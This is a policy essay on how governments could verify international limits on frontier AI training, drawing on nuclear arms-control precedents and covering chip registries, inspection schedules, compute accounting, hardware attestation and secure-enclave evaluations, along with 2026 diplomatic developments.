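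The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear tests in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions on site. They had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests but hadn't ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The treaty entered into force in 1990. The joint measurements gave both sides a method they had tried together, but didn't prove that either side was obeying the limit.

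Allies can go further and recognize each other's audits. A British regulator might accept an AAL-2 audit of an AI company by a Canadian firm, so the company would not need a second audit. Both governments would first need the same definition of AAL-2 and a way to inspect each other's auditors. Friendly governments are cautious about recognizing each other's Common Criteria certificates, so AAL-1 or AAL-2 is a realistic place to start.

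### Catching a breach in time

No arms control treaty can guarantee that inspectors will catch every violation. American officials settled for a more practical standard, which Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, explained to the Senate in 1988. If the other side broke a treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States should find out early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The time to detect a breach plus the time to respond must therefore be shorter than the time the cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage.

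The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Under the agency's *timeliness goals*, inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The deadlines are shorter for material that a country could turn into a weapon with less work.

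The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how much inspection two hostile states can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all 2,692 of their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors checked the initial counts and watched the destruction. In each of the first three years, each side could also conduct up to 20 short-notice inspections. For 13 years, Soviet inspectors worked outside a missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors outside one at Votkinsk in Russia.

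The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered outright, so finding a single one would have proved a breach. A compute cap is more like the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons without abolishing them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. START's inspectors mostly counted missiles and bombers, and the treaty's rules set how many warheads to attribute to each. AI inspectors would similarly have to count chips and estimate what the chips could do.

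The comparison between missiles and AI fails in two ways. Inspectors can watch a missile being cut in half, but a company that surrenders a model may have kept a copy on a few drives, so detecting a forbidden training run after it ends may be too late. Chips are also in ordinary use all over the world, and those training a forbidden model may look the same as those serving a chatbot.

Physics also fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs within a fairly narrow range, while nobody knows how much computing power would produce a decisive advantage. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that states could perfectly verify a technical limit that doesn't address the danger. The dangerous amount of computing power also falls as algorithms improve.

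### How often inspectors would have to look

A simple example shows what timely detection would require. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a government has hidden some chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and in practice achieves 40% of that. The length of a run in seconds is:

T = C / (N × s × u)

Here C is the number of operations in the run, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed it achieves. With 10,000 hidden chips, the run takes 10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days.

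In the worst case, the run starts just after an inspection, so inspectors can't catch it until the next one, a full interval later. The other government then needs time to analyze the evidence, demand an explanation and respond. If that takes R days, the longest safe interval between inspections is T − R.

Suppose R, the time governments need to prepare a response, is 60 days. For 10,000 hidden chips, inspectors could visit every 229 days and still catch the run in time. For 100,000 chips, no inspection schedule would work, because the run would finish a month before the response was ready. If the governments could cut R to 14 days, inspections every two weeks would be enough. Otherwise, inspectors would have to find the chips before the run started.

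That assumes an inspection always succeeds. If each visit has an independent 50% chance of finding the hidden chips, four visits have about a 94% chance of finding them. To fit all four into the 229 days, inspectors would need to visit every 57 days. The visits probably wouldn't be independent, though, since whatever hid the site from one team could hide it from the next.

Better algorithms make the schedule much harder to keep. The table assumes, for illustration, that the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every year and that the response still takes 60 days.

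| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same ability | Length of a run on 10,000 hidden chips | Longest safe interval between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 289 days | 229 days |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 145 days | 85 days |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 72 days | 12 days |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 36 days | None |

The safe interval between inspections shrinks much faster than the training run, because the time needed to respond to a violation stays the same as runs get shorter. Faster chips also shorten runs. An agreement with a fixed cap and a fixed inspection schedule could therefore go from having a comfortable safety margin to being useless in three years, even if no one broke it. The agreement would need to lower the cap on a set timetable or let a technical body revise the cap.

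Negotiators can also use the formula to find an equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. If inspections happen every 90 days and the response takes 60 days, a hidden run must last at least 150 days to be caught in time. About 19,300 chips would finish the run in exactly 150 days, so inspectors would need to be confident of finding any hidden group larger than that. A year later, they would need to be confident of finding any group larger than about 9,600.

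These figures may overstate how long inspectors would have to catch a cheater, because a cheater might not start from scratch. A company could legally train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then secretly copy it to the hidden site and continue training it there. The remaining 10^25 operations would take 10,000 chips only 29 days. The cap should therefore count all the computing power that went into a model, including its earlier versions, and inspectors should know where copies of models near the cap are kept.

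### Where the talks stand

By late November 2026, governments had made no agreement that would need this kind of inspection. The United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September. The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

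President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions. The article describes no separate session of the dialogue and no way to check the promise. Evidence of a breach would be inside secret command systems, which no company could show an auditor. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the meeting that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

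On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission launched a joint statement initiated by Finland and Norway. The statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and work toward an international institution that could "enable verification." Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign at the launch.

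Interest grew over the following weeks. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting in October, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, although taking part didn't mean signing. Experts from interested countries are now supposed to discuss possible international mechanisms. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked member states to set up a framework with independent oversight by next year.

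Britain and France signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November, along with seven other states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to working on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and building a public repository that could include test protocols and results. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," so a company could keep that promise with an AAL-1 audit or less.

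The declaration gives a supporting role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI institutes. The network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable across countries, which countries would need to recognize each other's audits. Its founding members included the United States but not China, so it is better placed to set common methods among allies than to check a rival's compliance.

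Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed in Paris, nor did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reports that Bessent did join the discussions. The American government seems willing to talk about testing but not to accept outside rules.

### Could verification be good enough, and when?

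Baker and colleagues conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They propose six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside the chips to monitor their network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

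The human layers could begin fairly soon because they need little new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The layers are also not fully independent, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower program and the interviews, and would probably make it harder to recruit spies. The technical layers don't have this weakness, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress, and they don't estimate when that will happen.

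Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race toward superintelligence, are somewhat more willing to start with imperfect tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates at least one mechanism as highly feasible, with a timescale of one to two years, and argues that several incomplete mechanisms could together form an effective system. It also suggests that good verification could help bring about an agreement, as it has in the past.

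The January paper on assurance levels, which said AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 with early investment, also has three authors from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative: Patricia Paskov, Ben Harack and Robert Trager. It says that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

These views overlap partly because some of the same people contributed to more than one of the papers. Miles Brundage is an author of both the RAND working paper and the January paper. Mauricio Baker, who led the RAND work, commented on *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, as did Nate Soares of MIRI. Their agreement that verification is possible is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. None of them has tested a full system against a government that was trying to cheat.

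Skeptics mostly doubt that an international agreement is politically feasible. Many analysts think a global standards body would achieve little without American and Chinese support, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, citing the Wall Street Journal. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

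This is a fair description of November 2026, but political will can change faster than engineers can build and test hardware. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival governments cooperated fairly quickly. If an AI disaster had the same effect, negotiators would have to use whatever tools already existed. That is a good reason to fund the research now, even if an agreement seems unlikely.

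### The political obstacles

An inspector who can confirm that a data center isn't training a forbidden model may also see military work, trade secrets and private data. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit inspections to very large operations and use tools that protect secrets. Soviet leaders resisted on-site inspection for most of the Cold War before accepting it in the late 1980s, so countries that refuse inspections today may accept them later.

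AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in November, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Export controls create a problem that the missile treaties didn't have, because a company that had obtained chips in spite of the controls would incriminate itself by declaring them. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for declared chips, which American politicians would find hard to defend. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the American chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to develop its own. Inspectors would therefore need methods that work on Chinese chips as well as Nvidia's.

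Countries with unequal computing power will find it hard to agree on a cap. An equal cap would stop the leader from using its advantage, while a cap proportional to each side's present computing power would make the follower's disadvantage permanent. Naval powers tried a proportional cap in 1922, when Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran reports. The countries pressing hardest for controls are mostly buyers of AI, according to reporter.gr, so they would give up less.

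Even a proven breach may have few consequences. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and after five years of argument the United States left the treaty. American intelligence had detected the missile, but that didn't bring Russia back into compliance. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the episode also suggests that inspection rights should last as long as the limits they protect.

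The evidence will often be unclear. If inspectors visit 100 data centers four times a year, and 5% of visits raise a false alarm, there will be 20 false alarms a year. A government that retaliated after every alarm would soon destroy the agreement, but it would miss a real breach if it ignored them all. Negotiators could agree in advance on how to respond. An alarm might lead to a second inspection within a week, and refusing to admit the inspectors would itself count as a breach. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, particularly if the devices that monitor chips could also switch them off. That would prevent one government from shutting down another's data centers on a pretext, but it would add days to a response that may be needed within two weeks.

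Finally, a government can legally withdraw from an agreement. Either party could leave the INF Treaty with six months' notice. In six months, 100,000 of the chips in the example above could complete six runs of 10^26 operations, and a government that had left would no longer need to hide them. An AI agreement could keep the limits and inspections in force during the notice period, so the other side would at least have time to prepare.

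## Checking for undeclared computing and training

In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it all accounted for. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons program. The earlier reports were correct but covered only what Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work in countries that accept it.

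An AI auditor needs the records of a declared training run to confirm that it stayed under a limit, but confirming that there was no other run requires knowing about every collection of chips that could have carried one out. The Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists the greater difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges.

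Brundage and colleagues want AAL-4 to detect even "relatively small" hidden training runs, but they don't give a size. No method can prove that nothing is hidden, so a usable finding would be an upper limit, such as "no more than 5,000 chips outside our records, with 95% confidence."

The level of assurance that verification can provide is limited by its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at undeclared ones. A government that knew this would commit its violations at an undeclared site, so the detection rate would be about 30%. Baker and colleagues make this point about verification in general. Better checks at declared sites therefore won't help much until inspectors can also find undeclared ones.

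### Registering chips from the factory onward

Code and data are easy to copy, but only a few factories can make the best AI chips. Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen able to make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Shavit designed a monitoring scheme based on the small number of factories in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Later proposals draw on this scheme.

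Observers would count the silicon wafers leaving each factory and follow them to the plants that cut and package the chips. A registry would then record each chip's unique number and its owner. If chips disappeared along the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report every sale or loss, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the registry. The packaging plants are less concentrated than the factories, so tracking becomes harder once the wafers leave the factories.

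The registry also has to stay accurate after the sale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, describes two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Alternatively, a chip can answer messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 km from the server. However, anyone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to sign its answers could fake the chip's location.

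Nvidia built optional software in 2025 that estimates a chip's location from such delays. It could help a company find its own missing chips, but a government that wanted to hide chips wouldn't install it. Tracking chips by paperwork has had less encouraging results under US export controls, as prosecutors have brought several cases against people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

Large data center operators buy most of these chips, and Shavit thinks they are well placed to report transfers. The registry should therefore be fairly cheap to keep, but replacing chips that lack secure hardware could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million, roughly the number of data center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

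### Finding data centers

A registry doesn't cover chips that were never registered, so governments also need to look for the buildings that house them. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts, and its server and cooling can roughly double that. At that rate, 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. Satellites may detect the power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat. Many factories use as much electricity, though, so high power use can justify suspicion but can't prove a violation. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and is much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

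Purchases provide separate evidence of undeclared computing. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, and a data center also needs specialized equipment from suppliers who keep their own records. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a company's cash flows add up and whether its stated activities make sense. For example, an AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

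Governments can do much of this checking without the other side's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates such methods from those that need access and those that need rules for advanced hardware. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by using satellites to count each other's missile silos. Data centers are harder to recognize than silos because they can look like warehouses.

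Baker and colleagues treat imagery, public information and supplier records only as supplements because a determined government could get around them. Scher and Thiergart also emphasize tracking chips over finding buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites. Imagery is still useful because it can show inspectors where to go.

### Inspecting at short notice

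Inspectors at a data center can count the chips, compare their numbers with the registry, and look for equipment or power cables that aren't on the plans. The notice period before a visit should be shorter than the time needed to remove the chips. Cameras and seals can cover the periods between visits. Nuclear inspectors also visit facilities during construction to check that the buildings match the declared design, and AI inspectors could do the same to look for hidden rooms.

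*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses the nuclear agency's tools one by one as possible models for AI. One of the most powerful, using a cloth to collect the tiny particles left by uranium enrichment, has no obvious AI equivalent. Inspectors can sometimes find these particles long after enrichment has stopped. Because training a model leaves no such residue, AI inspectors depend much more on records and on finding the chips.

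They don't need to examine every chip. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips and has misused 1,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors pick 300 at random, and any misused chip they examine shows signs of misuse, the chance of missing all 1,000 is about:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

If a company has registered 100,000 chips and misused 1,000 of them, inspectors who examine 300 registered chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. If the company had misused only 100, the same sample would have a 26% chance of including one, and inspectors would need to examine about 2,950 chips to get back to 95%. But if the company has another 10,000 chips that it never registered, even inspecting all 100,000 registered chips wouldn't reveal them.

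The calculation also assumes that a misused chip holds evidence. In Shavit's scheme, chips save fingerprints of the model in their memory at random times, and inspectors match these to the company's training records. If a chip saves an average of *f* fingerprints a day, its chance of saving at least one in *t* days is 1 − e^(−f × t). At one fingerprint every ten days, that chance is 95% after 30 days of misuse, which barely changes the sample size needed. At one every 100 days, it is only 26%, and inspectors would need to examine about 1,150 chips instead of 300. Saving fingerprints more often reduces the number of chips to inspect but slows the company's work.

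Shavit used a similar formula to estimate the size of a worldwide inspectorate. He assumed 10 million registered chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching a run ten times as large would take about a tenth as many inspections, because the run would use more chips, while having ten times as many chips in the world would require about ten times as many inspections.

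The estimate is encouraging, but it depends on a complete registry and access to every country. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Shavit suggests that companies, nonprofits and governments start by practicing inspections together. In one exercise, a separate team could swap 1% of the chips in a data center without telling the inspectors. Repeating this several times would show whether inspectors find a swapped chip in about 95% of visits.

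### Comparing declared work with chip-hours

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, a company could use some of them for work it hasn't declared. Compute accounting, which starts at AAL-3, compares the total time the chips were available with the time the declared work should have taken. The unit is the *chip-hour*, one chip running for one hour. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so the basic records exist.

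Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that, a forbidden run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, roughly a third of the company's computing, which would be hard to hide. If inspectors can account for all the computing to within 5%, the company could hide at most 10.8 million chip-hours, enough for a run of about 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

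The same 5% error is much more serious for a larger company. With a million chips, it would amount to 108 million chip-hours, enough for the whole forbidden run. An agreement should therefore set an absolute limit on unexplained computing, because a percentage limit would allow more of it as a company grows.

Much of the error comes from not knowing how efficiently the company works. One method that Baker and colleagues propose is:

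chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

Efficiency here is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose the company declares a run of 5 × 10^25 operations and says it took 34.7 million chip-hours, which implies 40% efficiency. If inspectors believe a well-run company would reach 50%, they would expect the run to take only 27.8 million. The other 6.9 million chip-hours could have been lost to inefficiency or used for a hidden project.

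If inspectors assume that companies use their chips very efficiently, they will wrongly suspect some honest companies, but assuming low efficiency leaves room for cheating. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly achieve around 50% efficiency. They suggest assuming a level that companies can reach in practice and helping less efficient companies reach it. This help could be awkward between rivals, because it would mean teaching the other side to use its chips better.

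Power sensors can provide a second estimate of how much computing a chip does, because the power it draws depends partly on how many operations it performs. Different kinds of work also produce different patterns of power use over time. Inspectors could install electricity meters inside tamper-evident seals and read them on site. A precise system might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

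Compute accounting is useful even when nobody is cheating because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a company that can't account for its computing may not fully understand what it is doing. But it is still a weak check on a rival government. Baker and colleagues think external sensors are best suited to situations where a small amount of undeclared work would not be a major concern. Inspectors also have to confirm that the declared work was real without exposing the company's secrets.

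### Examining hardware for tampering

Chips can help monitor their own use, for example by logging the fingerprints in Shavit's scheme or by signing a statement about what they are running. But the government under suspicion may control the chips, and perhaps also the company that designed them.

Most physical attacks on a chip leave damage that an inspector can find, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. To find changes made during manufacture, a laboratory would strip a chip one layer at a time, scan each layer under a microscope and compare the result with the published design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. A laboratory could work faster by stripping several identical chips to different depths at once.

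Destructive tests ruin the chips they examine. Finding at least one altered chip with 95% probability when 1% are altered would mean destroying about 300 randomly chosen chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $9 million, not counting the laboratory's work. If only 0.1% were altered, the chips destroyed would cost almost $90 million. Inspectors could cover far more chips with random checks of undamaged packaging and reserve destructive tests for a small sample.

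Chip manufacturers already use the basic method, taking chips apart to investigate faults. But a chip that matches its design may still be unsafe if the design contains a hidden flaw. Experts from both sides would have to study the design as well, and its owner might not want to disclose it.

Inspectors also have reason to be cautious about secure chips. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the protections of leading companies. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure computing technologies. A government would have far more money and time than those researchers, so inspectors shouldn't rely on a chip's reports alone.

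### Protecting and rewarding insiders

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Builders, technicians and suppliers may also notice a data center that isn't on the official list.

Suppose 50 people know about a hidden project, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With ten people, it falls to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and the chances wouldn't be independent in practice, but the example shows why a project that needs fewer people is harder to discover. AI that automates more research could weaken insider reporting as a check by reducing the number of people needed.

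Employees need more than permission to report if their employer watches whom they contact. Baker and colleagues propose sending all relevant staff on regular private visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit doesn't single anyone out. Inspectors could show employees relevant parts of the company's declaration and ask whether it matches what they know. An engineer who doesn't realize that a project broke the rules could still notice that its computing cluster is missing from the declaration. Both sides would agree on the topics in advance, to keep inspectors from using the visits to collect trade secrets.

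AAL-4 adds bounties for people who report unaccounted-for computing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that their information helps it collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A treaty might not produce fines to share, so governments would need to fund the rewards in advance. An employee who exposed a government's secret project might also need asylum for themselves and their family.

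California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their jobs involve managing those risks. A data center technician who noticed thousands of unlisted chips might not qualify. An audit law or contract that relies on insiders' reports should therefore also protect contractors and technical staff.

Insider reporting can also expose attempts to defeat the other checks. But a lack of reports might mean either that there is nothing to report or that people are afraid to speak up, so it is a poor basis for an AAL-4 finding by itself.

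### Four designs compared

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work says governments need to know where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting AIs can do. The main designs have much of this in common but differ in what they rely on most.

| Design | Main checks | Approach to hidden chips | Expected development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chips that log their activity, and random inspections | A registry from the factory onward | No date |
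| Baker and colleagues | Chip features, external devices, insiders, interviews and intelligence | Tracking chips from manufacture to disposal, backed by insiders and intelligence | Insider programs and interviews soonest; no date for the technical checks |
| Harack and colleagues | Monitoring hardware in data centers, and a shared data center that both sides have checked | Rules that cover small data centers as well as large ones | A few years of serious effort |
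| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, compute accounting and limits on connections between chips | Tracking chips and their supply chain | Inspections immediately, but years of research for most other methods |

Shavit's design is the most dependent on features inside the chips. Baker and colleagues want enough separate layers that a failure in one doesn't defeat the whole system. Harack and colleagues put less trust in the AI chips and more in separate monitoring hardware. They also make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and the use of AI for military secrets, so their conclusion that verification is possible is more impressive.

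In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on computing in data centers were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort, which means 2030 at the earliest. The January 2026 paper gives an earlier tentative date for AAL-4, late 2027. Harack is an author of both papers, so the difference probably reflects uncertainty more than a dispute between rival groups. The later date seems more realistic for a system that has to cover whole countries.

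Some components could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one kind of add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Its secure processor would record what was in a chip's memory or control which other chips that chip could connect to. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for research on such devices in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s. A further $2 million to $10 million was expected in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. They found that most of the research problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

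Under this proposal, researchers would build and pilot the tools, then expert attackers, possibly including intelligence agencies, would try to defeat them before anyone manufactures them in large numbers. Testing comes first because a flaw in a physical device is much more expensive to fix once there are millions of copies.

### The hardest gaps

A registry that starts today would miss chips that companies bought years ago. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners declare their existing chips, that inspectors confirm the declarations, and that the chips then stay under observation. Sales records could help find undeclared chips. Even a small gap matters. If the registry missed 0.5% of 4 million chips, those 20,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days, assuming they were as fast as H100s. Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer ones become faster,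 but until then inspectors can't rule out hidden runs small enough to be done on the old chips they haven't found.

Training spread over many sites weakens monitoring that covers only large data centers. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will lose little efficiency, and would therefore extend monitoring to small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that collections of around 5,000 chips might contribute to a larger run. They suggest limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep fast internal connections but have only enough outside capacity to answer users' questions. Registries and insider reports remain useful because neither depends on finding a large data center.

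Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from ordinary use, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which resembles serving customers. A power meter may not show the difference, and connection limits designed for conventional training may work less well. The best available answer is to require companies to declare all large-scale computing, including ordinary use, and to have inspectors check what happened to the results. This is more intrusive and expensive, but inspectors who monitored only what a company called "training" could miss some of the most important work.

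Retraining an existing model for a dangerous purpose may take a tiny fraction of the computing used to create it. Compute accounting can't rule this out, because the work could easily fit within the measurement error. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights inside a secure data center and monitoring that site closely. Inspectors could then concentrate on every use of a few dangerous models instead of trying to detect every small computing job in the world.

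That only works while the weights stay on monitored hardware. If someone has already stolen or published them, people can modify the model on hardware that no inspector monitors. Baker and colleagues expect that, as chips and algorithms improve, it will eventually become impractical to prevent everyone from reaching a given level of capability. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defenses before similar abilities spread.

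## Checking declared work without exposing secrets

A government could check how a rival company trained a model by taking its data, code and weights and repeating the training, but it would then have a copy of the model. Evidence about how a company guards its weights is just as sensitive, since it would help a thief. A nondisclosure agreement may be enough between a company and its auditor, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service.

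Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with warheads. They want to know that a closed container holds a real warhead, but detailed measurements of its radiation would reveal the design. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on a device called an information barrier. A detector reads the gamma rays from the container, and a computer in a sealed box compares them with those of weapons-grade plutonium. The device then shows a green or red light without revealing the measurements to anyone.

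The warhead's owner may worry that the box secretly stores data, and the inspector may worry that it always shows green. The two sides can reduce both worries by building several boxes together, picking one at random to use and taking others apart. Even then, a green light means only that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium, not that the plutonium is in a warhead.

### Attestation

Attestation has a similarly narrow purpose, which is to identify the software a chip is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which depends on hashes.

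1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret in each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature.
2. As the chip starts up, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and that number, so the company can't reuse an old report.
4. The verifier builds the same software from its public source code and compares the hashes. It sends its data only if they all match.

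If the hashes also cover the model's weights, a verifier can check that the company deployed the exact model it tested. A hash reveals even small changes that the statistical signatures used at AAL-2 can miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this use of attestation is one to four years away and leaves open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough.

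The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which writes the lowest layers of software and keeps the source code private. According to Trask and colleagues, the guarantee holds as long as the manufacturer and the operator of the computers don't collude. That assumption is reasonable for a British auditor using an American cloud service. A Chinese inspector who had to trust Intel and Nvidia, or an American inspector who had to trust Huawei, would want a stronger guarantee.

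### Testing a model that neither side can copy

An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. In a confidential test, the company puts its model in the enclave and the evaluator adds private questions. Both check the attestation and approve the code. The enclave then runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

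The code may be secret too, which makes it hard for the other side to approve. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each party hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the questions can't leak, but doesn't learn how the model works.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for such checks, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AISI in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners tested GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and running the model took 71 seconds. Since neither the model nor the data was secret, the pilot tested the procedure more than its ability to protect secrets.

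A test with real secrets came two years later. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without either side seeing the other's material. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

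This solves a problem for AAL-1 auditors, who otherwise give their private questions to the company each time they use its API. The protection was incomplete, though. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and checked the attestation, so AVERI still had to rely partly on Google for its protection.

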